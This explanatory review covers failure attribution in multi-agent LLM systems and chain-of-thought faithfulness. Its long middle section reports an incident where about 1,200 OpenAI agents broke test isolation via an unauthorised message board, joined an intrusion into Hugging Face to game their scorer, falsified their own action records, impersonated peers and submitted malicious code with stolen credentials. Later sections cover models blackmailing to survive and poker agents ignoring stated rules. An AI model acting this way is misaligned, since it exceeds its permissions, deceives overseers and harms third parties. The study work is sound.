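If both kinds of log count equally, as in the 2025 averages, Claude Opus 5 has the highest agent score (74.4%) and GPT-5.6 Terra has the highest step score (44.0%). BLADE's step score, averaged the same way, is 42.5%, but that covers the whole dataset. With so few test logs, the order of these systems could easily change.

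Other papers also report the best results in their own comparisons. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) claims the best step accuracy on both kinds of Who&When log. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) reran ten earlier methods with two current models. Their method follows handoffs and repeated content back from the final result, then gives the model detailed records of the connected steps and a brief overview of the whole run. It was the most accurate in every setting, beating the best rival by 1.84 to 3.26 points while using 66% to 90% less text. Luo and colleagues gave the model the correct answer on Who&When and Guo and colleagues did not, so their results shouldn't be ranked together.

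*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher score for artificial failures. Its simple ranking program, trained on labelled logs, compares the words and word fragments in each step and contains no language model. The program found the exact step in 90.86% of the artificial failures in Who&When Pro. When trained on logs from TraceElephant, it found the exact step in only 27.06% of that dataset's natural failures.

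The gap may arise partly because inserted errors leave marks. Guo and colleagues found that in 636 of the 811 Magentic-One runs in Who&When Pro, the inserted step was the only one whose text differed from the system's progress record. They removed that record before testing. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that in another system in the dataset, the agent's written reasoning stops at the inserted error. A program can use such marks to locate the error without identifying what went wrong. Training set size may also matter, since Who&When Pro has 6,257 text logs and TraceElephant about 220.

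### What happens inside a model that misses the step

Zheng and colleagues also asked whether models that name the wrong step still carry information about the right one. They recorded the activations of seven small open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, at the end of each step in a log. They trained a linear probe, a classifier that scores each step by a weighted sum of its activations, to separate the labelled steps from the others. On new logs, they took the highest-scoring step as the probe's prediction.

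The probe beat every prompting method on step accuracy, for all seven models and both kinds of log. Here are the figures for the three largest:

| Model | Logs | Best prompt | Probe | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | CaptainAgent | 14.3% | 47.6% | 30.2% |
| Qwen 7B | Magentic-One | 7.1% | 28.6% | 10.7% |
| Gemma 4B | CaptainAgent | 11.1% | 44.4% | 22.2% |
| Gemma 4B | Magentic-One | 7.1% | 21.4% | 17.9% |
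| Llama 3B | CaptainAgent | 22.2% | 46.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3B | Magentic-One | 7.1% | 28.6% | 25.0% |

Zheng and colleagues call this difference a "knows-but-won't-say" gap, but the comparison does not quite justify the name. Unlike the prompted model, the probe learned from labelled examples, so it may have picked up regularities in the labels, such as which agents usually fail or how far into a log the error tends to come. Duan and colleagues' program shows that a trained classifier can use a log's wording without any activations. A similar classifier trained on the same Who&When logs would be a fairer comparison, but Zheng and colleagues compare the probe only with prompting and their own grafting technique.

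Grafting provides better evidence, because it works through the model's own answer. It uses attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Zheng and colleagues used labelled logs to find "locator" heads, whose attention falls most heavily on the responsible step just before the model answers. They also found "writer" heads, which contribute most to the step number the model gives. On a new log, the software chooses a step by a vote across the locator heads, then pushes the writer heads' output towards that step's number.

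This raised step accuracy above the best prompt in all 14 combinations of model and log type, though often by less than the probe did. The locator heads' vote therefore contained usable information that the model's ordinary answer did not reflect. In override terms, something else in the model overrode these heads' vote. The experiment doesn't identify what that was, or show that the model compared the two candidates. It also provides little evidence about large models, since GPT-5.6 Terra's ordinary answers on the CaptainAgent logs were more accurate than any of the probes.

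### When several agents could have prevented the failure

All these scores assume that each failure has one correct answer. In the version of the presidents run with a verifier, correcting either the misreading or the approval would have made the run succeed. Both errors pass the but-for test, so causation alone can't select one of them. Who&When picks the earlier error, while *Seeing the Whole Elephant* picks the last point where an agent should have checked the work and didn't. A model that names the verifier is therefore correct only under the second rule.

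Some datasets already relax the assumption. According to *DeFA* (2026), certain logs in Who&When Pro have several acceptable answers. Another option is to give each agent a degree of responsibility. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern defined this as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the agent's own action becomes decisive. For the misreading and the approval, k is 0, so each has a responsibility of 1. If three reviewers all reject a refund and two rejections are enough to block it, one other vote has to change before a reviewer's own vote becomes decisive, so each reviewer has a responsibility of 1/2. Unlike Shapley values, these degrees don't have to add up to 1, so two agents can each be fully responsible.

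Du and Chen's Audita uses a version of this measure that also accounts for each agent's duties. They tested it on groups of agents solving arithmetic problems, with errors inserted on purpose. The average responsibility error was 0.589 for the all-at-once judge from Who&When, 0.223 for Shapley values, and slightly lower for Audita. Without information about duties, Audita's error rose to 0.408. The test favours Audita because the reference scores come from the same measure that Audita calculates, but the results still show that naming a single agent can be a poor description of a shared failure.

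Leaving the cause of a failure open is sometimes the safest choice. *CARE* (2026) describes a process for improving customer-service agents using their failures. Where possible, it reruns a failed case while separately varying the model, its instructions and its tools. If this does not isolate a cause, the process labels the failure as having several causes or an unknown one. Otherwise, it might attribute a tool's fault to the model, which would then learn to work around a broken tool that should have been repaired.

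## Reconstructing influence among 1,200 agents: the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation on cybersecurity tests communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the test tasks were impossible to complete as intended, and the agents were mostly looking for information that would help them trick the automated scorer.

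Unlike the teams in Who&When, whose logs a reader could compare with each agent's role, the 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident were a group that nobody had designed, with no official roles or reporting lines. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, worked out who had directed whom from the records the agents left behind. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another research organisation.

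### What the investigators had

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. OpenAI gave them a copy of the agents' message board, which had about 1.2 million entries. Most entries were fragments of files, and reassembling them left more than 70,000 distinct messages and files. OpenAI also supplied about 1,300 transcripts, each recording a single agent's actions and chain of thought, including which posts it read.

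This works only if the set of transcripts includes those from the agents that mattered. On their second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether the set was complete, they picked random messages from the board and looked in the set for the agent that had written each one. They found the authors of only three of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the activity.

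For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search to select transcripts, looking for any agent that had used the board. The investigators could then trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that posted them, and six more to a particular agent. If they had stopped after the second visit, their map of who directed whom would have lacked most of its branches, and they could not have told this from the map.

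The larger set still has gaps, partly because system resets erased sections of some transcripts. One agent found its own messages on the board and could not remember sending them. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the transcripts cover just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

### Rebuilding times, categories and readers

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. An investigator needs those times because a message can influence only what its reader does afterwards. The team therefore searched for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by checking a clock, and spaced the steps between two such moments evenly. If T₁ and T₂ are the two known times and n is the number of steps between them, step k gets the time:

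t = T₁ + (k/n)(T₂ − T₁)

If an agent saw 14:00 on the clock and then 14:30 sixty steps later, its twentieth step after the first reading would be assigned the time 14:10.

To check the method, the investigators hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. This test overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and times within a cluster are the easiest to estimate. Where known times were sparse, or near the start or end of a transcript, errors could reach hours, and the largest was about nine hours.

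Agents usually began their messages with a label such as ASK, ANSWER or HOLD, which made the messages easier to sort. Text-matching rules put about 37,000 messages from 7 to 13 July under information and ideas, and about 19,000 under questions and requests. Only 3,810 had a label for coordination, which covers plans, assignments, holds and vetoes. The rules match the form of a message rather than its meaning, so an agent that assigned work under the label ASK would not be counted as a coordinator.

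To link writers to readers, the team used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's publicly available models. It read every transcript in sections and picked out the most important messages the agent had posted or read in each section. A message counted as read only if the agent did something with it. The model also scored, from 1 to 5, how much each message had changed what its reader did.

These links are better evidence of influence than an exposure graph. But the score is a model's judgement of one recorded run, and nobody checked that judgement by rerunning an agent without the message. The method also produced about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, more than the team had found on the board. It counted some messages twice and probably included others that agents tried but failed to post.

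### The tree of assignments

One agent, which the report calls PHASEONE[big] (part of its name is redacted), gave out far more work than most. It arrived about ten hours after the board began and took over the notes of the board's founder, an agent with the same task but a smaller remaining budget. PHASEONE[big] then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, many of which passed parts of their work on. Following these messages from agent to agent produces a tree with PHASEONE[big] at the root.

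Wijk and colleagues estimate that PHASEONE[big] sent about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators became more active. These percentages are rough because the investigators used different methods to count its assignments and the total.

PHASEONE[big] also influenced agents it did not message itself. Of 30 agents chosen at random, 9 had at some point received an assignment that traced back to it, directly or through other agents. That is 30%, but with a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to nearly 50%. The tree of 30 agents pictured in the web version of the report is a different sample. Wijk and colleagues drew it only from agents already known to be downstream of PHASEONE[big], so it shows how assignments travelled but not how many agents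 they reached.

An agent's place in the tree means only that it received an assignment, not that it did the work or would have done something else without the assignment. Many agents were already working on the same projects before PHASEONE[big] began to organise them, so some of its assignments may have changed nothing.

Counterfactual replay could have tested this, but the investigators could not run it for most agents. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available, but replaying them faithfully would have required restoring the board and each agent's working environment as they were at that moment.

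The tree also leaves out influence other than assignments, and that influence may have mattered more. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face, and another reproduced the result and posted it on the board. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to more than 90%. PHASEONE[big] was not one of the attack's main coordinators. An investigator looking only at assignments would therefore have trouble explaining the largest change of direction in the incident.

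### HOLD, VETO and STOP

The agents shared files and tools, and developed signals to avoid interfering with each other's work. They used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, VETO to reject a proposed action, and STOP to call for an activity to end. The signals worked only if other agents chose to respect them.

In the clearest case, an agent was considering emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It questioned in its chain of thought whether this was appropriate, and it asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security). The first agent then wrote in its reasoning, "Clear VETO, do not email."

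Few logs record an override as fully as this one, which includes the proposal, the objection, the reason and the response. It doesn't include the default, which is what the first agent would have done if nobody had answered. That agent had asked for consent, so it might have waited, or it might have taken silence as permission. Without knowing which, an investigator can't say whether the veto prevented the email.

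In other cases the agents said explicitly what would happen if no one replied. One announced a risky proposal and said it would go ahead unless another agent objected. It waited about 40 seconds, received no reply and went ahead. The record contains no dispute, but the other agents barely had time to read the proposal.

Another agent, D, used the same rule more carefully. A shared file had disappeared, and D's teammate B, the only agent allowed to replace it, was not responding. D had a copy but hesitated to break that restriction. It checked how long an agent had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when no one vetoed this. When B returned, it thanked D and said it would hold off making changes itself.

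Agents also ignored holds. One agent noted that many others were violating a hold, but decided to obey it. Another found that someone had overwritten a shared code repository despite its HOLD, and planned to restore the correct version and post a VETO. Warnings could have a broader effect. When an agent volunteered for a dangerous experiment on its own system and never reported back, others told everyone not to repeat it, and agents became much more cautious about similar tests.

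None of these signals established who had the authority to give them, because any agent could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began signing messages cryptographically, and by the end of that day 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages. A valid signature showed that an order came from the holder of a particular key, but not that the holder was entitled to give it. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

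### Who asked, and why an agent agreed

The board and the transcripts can usually show who asked whom to do what, and whether the recipient read the request. Why a recipient complied has to be inferred, as in the case of one agent that decided to sacrifice its own task.

The agent KAM1196A had promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly make its own task fail, but then tried to postpone it by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that KAM1196A's run had already lost its value and that the result would "save hundreds" of others. In its reasoning, KAM1196A mentioned a gut feeling against throwing away its remaining budget. It then cited fairness, the benefit to others and the low value of its own run, and decided to keep the promise.

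The investigators documented the promise, the delay and the pressure, but they reconstructed the urging message from two fragments and are not certain that these belong together. They did not confirm that KAM1196A ran the experiment.

KAM1196A's stated reasons closely match the arguments in the message, as they would if the message had persuaded it. But it might have kept its promise anyway and taken its justification from the most recent message. It might also have been acting on its training. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, and an agent trained this way might agree to many requests from its peers, whatever arguments came with them.

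The reasons for joining the attack raise the same problem on a larger scale. A model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tagged the motives in their reasoning. An agent could have several tags.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
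| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| A direct assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program that the agent had to attack in its test | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

These figures suggest that orders played a small part and that most agents joined for the sake of their own tests, but the investigators had no time to check the tags in detail. An agent may also have learned from the board that information about the scorer was worth having, in which case other agents would have partly shaped its own motive. At least one agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its intended scope but continued, citing its impossible task and the other agents' example.

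### Falsified records

Agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. They expect the true share to be somewhat higher, because the model that searched for falsified entries missed some known cases. They also cannot rule out falsification that left no evidence, but they think it unlikely. If it had happened, they would expect to find some moderately sophisticated attempts as well, and they found none. That argument is reasonable, but it relies on the same imperfect search.

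The record of which agent asked another to do something is more reliable than the record of what the recipient did next, because false entries in it are easier to detect. A message from one agent to another should appear in the writer's transcript, on the board and in the reader's transcript, so a false entry in one place would conflict with the other two. An action that an agent took on its own system may appear only in its own transcript, in which case there is no other record to check it against.

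The board's messages may not be fully reliable either. Agents sometimes tried to edit or delete them. The investigators saw no attempt succeed, but by 19 July, the day before OpenAI made its copy, agents had gained administrator rights over a system that hosted the board.

### A model as investigator

Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation", after "slop", slang for low-quality AI output. His main conclusion was that researchers lack good ways to understand what large groups of agents are doing and why.

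GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. Some of its errors went unnoticed for a while. It once left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and once invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators also suspect that it exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. That would affect the account of PHASEONE[big], because the estimate of its share of assignments depends on the model's classifications.

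The model's analyses also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The first analysis did not clearly describe this as malicious and deceptive. A second analysis suggested that the first might have been too severe, partly because other agents on the board had approved the submission. This treated the board as an authority, although neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had given the board power to approve anything.

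In *Digital pantograph*, Sloan raises two objections to this way of working. A deceptive model could read the transcripts of related models and report finding nothing. Even an honest model answers only the questions it is given, whereas a person reading the documents also thinks of new ones. The investigation gives some support to the second objection. The first search for deception missed the falsified records, and the investigators added a search for them only on their third visit, after following up earlier results.

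The investigators defend their use of a model by saying that three people could not have read the material in the time available. They noticed no lies in the model's analysis but admit they might have missed some. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt saw no strong reason to expect sabotage from the model this time, but thinks future investigations probably won't have that reassurance. Repeating the classifications with another developer's model could help reveal bias, though two models can make the same mistakes.

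### The dispute over access

OpenAI defined the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The agreement covered seven questions about what the agents did and why. It excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

These limits affect where the tree of assignments can begin. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists unexpected communication between agents as early as May. The investigators could trace assignments back to PHASEONE[big] and its predecessor, but they could not find out whether agents had begun organising through message boards in those earlier runs.

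OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report. It allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so the report paraphrases the rest. The paraphrasing matters most for questions of motive, where a small change of wording can make an agent seem more or less willing. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

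They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They still stand by their conclusions.

Before the report came out, METR said outside researchers should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. At OpenAI, the investigators could interview staff and had most of the transcripts, but they could not run the main model, and the agreement excluded the causes in training from the investigation.

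Some critics object to calling the investigation independent, since OpenAI, the company under investigation, chose the scope, could cut the text and controls access to future incidents. Wijk and colleagues point out that OpenAI answered their questions, invited them back twice and provided more data when they found gaps. They call this a strong precedent. The extra visits fixed the most serious problem with the transcripts but left the excluded questions unanswered.

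The main alternative source is OpenAI's own account, which is 37 pages long according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), compared with 91 for the outside report. The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* notes that OpenAI's version quotes essentially none of the agents' reasoning. Readers therefore depend on the outside investigators' excerpts and paraphrases to judge why an agent accepted a veto or gave up its own task.

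## When an agent overrules the rule it has just stated

The investigators of the Hugging Face incident could read an agent's reasons for accepting a veto, but they could not calculate what those reasons implied. In poker, if an agent writes down two numbers and a rule for comparing them, anyone can work out which action follows. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) uses this to find where a poker agent's action departs from its written reasoning.

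### Equity, pot odds and one call

In Texas Hold'em, each player combines two private cards with up to five shared ones. A player who faces a bet can fold (give up the hand), call (match the bet) or raise (bet more). The hand's equity is its chance of winning the pot. The pot odds are the price of a call as a share of the pot after the call. If the pot holds P chips and a call costs C, then:

pot odds = C / (P + C)

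A call with equity e wins P with probability e and loses C otherwise. Ignoring later bets, its average gain is eP − (1 − e)C, which is positive exactly when e is greater than the pot odds. If the pot holds 50 chips and a call costs 10, the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167. With an equity of 0.42, a call gains 0.42 × 50 − 0.58 × 10 = 15.2 chips on average.

Wang's agents had to write four labelled lines: their equity, the pot odds, a rule and a decision. Under the rule, the agent folds if its equity is below the pot odds, raises if its equity exceeds them by more than 0.05, and otherwise calls. In one logged decision, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, wrote an equity of 0.42 and pot odds of 0.167. The threshold for raising was therefore 0.217, so the rule required a raise. Haiku restated the rule correctly and then wrote "call". It explained that the hand's "marginal strength against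 multiple opponents" did not justify raising.

This is an override within a single answer, because the rule gave "raise" but "call" took effect. The retailer's payment software can enforce its $500 limit, but the poker rule is only a sentence in the model's output, and nothing forces the model to follow it in the next line.

Wang attributes such calls to hedging language that overrides the rule. In the logged text, however, the remark about marginal strength comes after the decision. A language model writes in order, so the remark cannot have caused the call, although the same judgement may have affected the model before it wrote it down.

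The call may also have been good poker. Comparing equity with pot odds shows whether calling is better than folding, but whether raising is better than calling depends on how the opponents would respond, which the rule ignores. Wang describes the rule as a simplified reference, not an ideal strategy. The prompt supplied the rule's exact wording, so Haiku disobeyed an instruction it had just copied out rather than a principle it had chosen.

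### From reasoning to conclusion, and from conclusion to action

Wang checks separately whether the agent's stated decision follows from its numbers and rule, and whether the agent then sends that decision to the game.

The second step was almost perfect when agents wrote their conclusion on a labelled line. It looked much worse when a program guessed the conclusion from ordinary sentences:

| Model | Action contradicts guessed conclusion | Action contradicts labelled conclusion |
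|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | too few cases | 1.4% |

The guessing program searched for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last one it found. Agents often mention several options before choosing, so the program frequently picked an option the agent had rejected. It also found a conclusion in only 51% of Haiku's answers. The labelled figures are also incomplete for DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, because only 62% of its answers included the label. The 1.4% figure covers only those answers.

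The earlier *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) reported a "knowing-doing gap" between models' reasoning and their actions. A judge model scored how well the two matched at about 1.53 to 1.87 out of 2. Wang's results suggest that much of this gap lies between the reasoning and the stated decision. A single score for the whole answer cannot separate that gap from one between the stated decision and the action.

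### Mistakes towards caution

Wang studied the first step by running 150 hands with Haiku in all four seats. Haiku filled in the labelled lines properly in 1,928 decisions. For each decision, software estimated the true equity from 500 simulated deals and applied nearly the same rule to get a reference action. Haiku chose that action 62.1% of the time. The table breaks down the remaining decisions that Wang could interpret and includes a similar run of 200 hands with DeepSeek-Reasoner.

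| Source of the error | Haiku (653 errors) | DeepSeek-Reasoner (466 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated equity wrong by more than 0.15 | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Stated rule misapplied | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Close to a threshold | 28.8% | 40.1% |

Haiku misapplied the rule 218 times, and in 99.5% of these cases it erred towards caution by calling, checking (staying in without betting) or folding when the rule implied a raise. Wang argues that an agent unable to compare the numbers would err about equally in both directions.

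That argument depends on how often the rule implied each action, which the paper does not report. Any departure from a raise is cautious, so if the rule implied a raise in most of Haiku's hands, even random slips would be mostly cautious. The size of the mistakes is better evidence against an arithmetic problem. On average, Haiku's stated equity was 0.19 above the threshold for raising, a difference that is hard to misread.

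Wang also tested whether an instruction could reduce the mistakes. At a new table, two Haiku agents received the original prompt, and two received an instruction to apply the rule mechanically. Misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and agreement with the reference action rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. Haiku can therefore follow the rule more often than it does by default. But the new prompt told the agents not to comment on the quality of the hand and also to raise "even with a weak-looking hand". Either change could have produced the improvement, so the test does not show that hedging caused the mistakes.

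DeepSeek-Reasoner misapplied the rule in only 3.1% of its fully parsed decisions, compared with 11.3% for Haiku. But caution may have affected its play earlier, when it estimated equity. About four-fifths of its larger estimation errors were underestimates. If the estimate is too low, a call or a fold can follow correctly from the rule, and checking only the later steps won't reveal a problem. Wang's data do not show whether DeepSeek-Reasoner leaned towards caution or was just bad at estimating.

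Another of Wang's results, that supplying a rule does not reliably help, is weaker than it looks. When the prompt gave agents a rule without asking them to show their work, Haiku matched the reference action 54.6% of the time, compared with 53.1% with no rule. But this version of the rule allowed an agent to "call or raise" whenever its equity exceeded the pot odds, while the reference usually required a raise, so an agent that followed the rule by calling could be marked wrong.

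The study is a single-author preprint, and its breakdown of errors covers one game and two models. Its best-supported result is that the method a researcher uses to extract a conclusion can multiply the apparent rate of contradiction by more than ten.

### Explanations after the first betting round

*TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also audited explanations in poker, in games where six language models played one another and five simple programs. Before acting, each agent wrote a short explanation covering the strength of its hand, its attitude to risk and its goal. A language model and a rule-based program then audited 2,427 decisions. They classed an explanation as "rationalised" if it contradicted the game or the action, gave an implausible reason, or omitted a relevant belief.

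| Stage of the hand | Rationalised, according to the model | Rationalised, according to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Before any shared cards | 31% | 15% |
| Three shared cards | 61% | 27% |
| Four shared cards | 64% | 33% |
| Five shared cards | 65% | 39% |

The word "rationalised" suggests that an agent chose first and found its reasons afterwards. Neither auditor could observe whether this happened. The model's input was the state of the game, the explanation, the action and the agent's notes on its opponents. Its instructions required a low mark for any explanation that disagreed with the hand's calculated strength, so an agent that overrated its hand and bet heavily for that reason would get a low mark for accurately explaining its decision. The program flagged all 278 high-risk actions, so its verdicts depended heavily on the action itself.

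The figures show that explanations fitted the game less well once shared cards appeared. Some of this measured decline may come from the auditors, since Wang and colleagues found that individual models agreed less with a stricter rule-based check in the later rounds.

The TriEx agents also kept numerical ratings of their opponents, which the researchers edited to see whether play would change. After they edited an opponent's aggressiveness rating, 15% to 32% of actions differed from the original run, depending on the model. When they reran the same decisions with the rating unchanged, 15% to 29% differed. Wang and colleagues reply that the edits moved actions in the expected direction 89% of the time. But for one model, Qwen3-32B, the share of raises grew by about four percentage points whether they increased or decreased the rating. This looks more like ordinary variation between runs than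 the influence of a belief.

### Replacing a step and running the agent again

Comparing written steps with one another cannot show whether the later ones depend on the earlier ones. Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, tests this by changing a step, which is counterfactual replay applied to an agent's reasoning. An agent built on GPT-4o first answers a question with written reasoning. A second model rewrites the first step to contradict the original, and the agent continues from there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then rates the similarity S of the old and new answers between 0 and 1. The faithfulness score is:

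φ = 1 − S

A score near 0 means the answer hardly changed. Khanzadeh counts this as a violation if the planted step was a strong enough contradiction. The violation rate was 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics. In one case, the agent's final answer was almost identical to the original even though the planted step was a denial that humans cause global warming. Khanzadeh concludes that the written reasoning is often "Reasoning Theater", meaning that the answer comes from knowledge already stored in the model.

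These percentages should be treated with caution. Khanzadeh, the paper's author, describes a set of 500 questions but reports an audit of 30 reasoning traces. The three rates cannot all come from those 30, because the smallest groups that could produce them total 40 traces. Khanzadeh also reports no placebo reruns, so chance may account for some of the changed answers in mathematics.

#### The 2023 experiments

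The method is older than the agents. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They made four kinds of change to its reasoning:

- They cut the reasoning short and asked for an answer at once.
- They inserted a mistake and let the model continue from it.
- They reworded the reasoning.
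- They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots.

The first two changes tested whether the answer depends on the reasoning, and the results varied greatly by subject. Writing out its reasoning changed the model's answer on more than 60% of algebra problems, but on fewer than 10% of questions in three sets of mostly school-level science. Rewording made little difference to accuracy, which is evidence against a hidden code in the phrasing. The dots did not help, so extra computing time alone did not explain the benefit of reasoning.

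On seven of the eight sets, a smaller model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often after reasoning than the large one did. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a more capable model can often answer confidently without writing anything first. The same explanation fits Project Ariadne's results, in which GPT-4o's answers depended least on the written steps for questions about well-known facts.

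Lanham and colleagues drew more modest conclusions than Khanzadeh. They had no separate way to observe the model's real reasoning, and they treated each test as a way to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness. They noted that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer may still accurately describe how it reached that answer.

### When the model corrects the planted step

An unchanged answer can have an innocent explanation. Suppose the supervisor in the refund case is reasoning towards holding the refund, and an engineer inserts the sentence "The delivery address did not change." The supervisor rereads the file, writes that the address did change, and holds the refund. Project Ariadne would count this as a violation, but the supervisor's reasoning may have worked as it should, with the corrected sentence leading to the hold.

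Khanzadeh concedes that agents often notice the contradiction and return to their original answer, but calls this "catastrophic" for faithfulness, which overstates the result. The result shows that agents can keep their answer when they are free to correct the planted sentence. An experiment would also have to prevent the correction to show that the answer did not depend on the reasoning at all.

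Repetition causes a similar problem. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes cases where deleting or rewording a single step had little effect because the model could recover the answer from the others. Similarly, if three reviewers all reject a refund, removing one doesn't change the outcome. To account for this, *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) measures a step's effect twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once after altering the numbers in them.

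Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, object to planted sentences in general, because the model might never have written them. They studied scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or expose private information. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage this had almost no effect. The researchers then let the model continue from the same point many times and selected continuations in which it expressed the same idea, such as doubt, in its own words. These had much larger effects, and for some ideas eliminated the harmful behaviour. A small effect from a planted sentence may therefore mean only that the model ignored an unnatural interruption.

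The same technique can test whether a stated motive affects a model's decision. Models in the blackmail scenario sometimes wrote that their own survival came first. Macar and colleagues regenerated the reasoning until that idea no longer appeared, and the model's choices hardly changed. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. The stated concern for survival therefore did little to produce the decision.

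### What a contradiction can establish

Haiku's logged call shows that the rule, as written, did not determine the decision. The four lines and some arithmetic are enough to establish this without access to the model's activations, but they don't show what did determine it. A general leaning towards caution, the number of opponents, or something unrelated to poker could have produced the same word. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models playing other strategic games often failed to turn accurate beliefs into the best action, partly because they favoured particular answer letters.

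When the steps agree, it is harder to tell what produced the decision. The rule may have produced it, or the model may have already been likely to reach it and then written an equity that justified it. The four lines would be consistent in either case. They may also omit an influence, as experiments with planted cues have shown.

The order of the text also does not show when the agent made its choice. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model move through a small maze and interrupted its reasoning at many points to see which move it would choose. On average, its preferred move changed six times before settling. It typically settled about halfway through the reasoning, so much of the later text came after the choice. In all but one of 753 decisions where the text contained a clear commitment, the preference had settled before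 that commitment.

The earlier text still affected the decision. When Okcu and colleagues moved partial reasoning from one decision into another, the model's choice tended to follow the transplanted reasoning. Written reasoning can thus steer a decision even if the text states the choice only after the model has made it, so that statement is poor evidence of when or why the model chose.

The test suggested for the supervisor's address change would be more informative for Haiku's call. An engineer would keep the first three lines, including the equity of 0.42, and vary only the number of opponents in the description of the game. If Haiku raised equally often against one opponent and against several, the "multiple opponents" it mentioned would have made no difference to the call.

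## Whether a judge model's stated reasons caused its verdict

Researchers test judge models much as an engineer could test Haiku's poker call. They add a cue that has no bearing on quality, such as a label naming a text's author, then check whether the verdict changes and whether the judge's explanation mentions the cue. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) did this in *Faithful or Fabricated?* with judges that pick the better of two summaries.

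### Labels on equivalent summaries

A judge might favour a summary labelled as a language model's work because language models write better summaries. When Tapwal and colleagues compared language models with older programs that extract sentences from a document, the judges preferred the language model at least 97% of the time. To separate the effect of the label from that of quality, the researchers had one language model write both summaries in each pair as paraphrases of each other. Two people checked 100 pairs and rated 94 and 92 of them, respectively, as ties.

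Each judge then saw the pairs under five conditions:

- *Blind*: the summaries carry no labels
- *Truth*: summary 1 carries the label of a language model, and summary 2 that of an older program
- *Flip*: the two labels change places
- *Placebo*: the summaries carry credible badges that contain no useful information
- *Reveal-After*: the judge decides under flipped labels, then sees the "true" ones and may revise its verdict

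"Truth" is a misleading name for these pairs, since a language model wrote both summaries.

The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows how often each one preferred summary 1 in 1,000 verdicts. The prompt asked directly for a verdict and a short explanation.

| Judge | Blind | Truth | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 960 |
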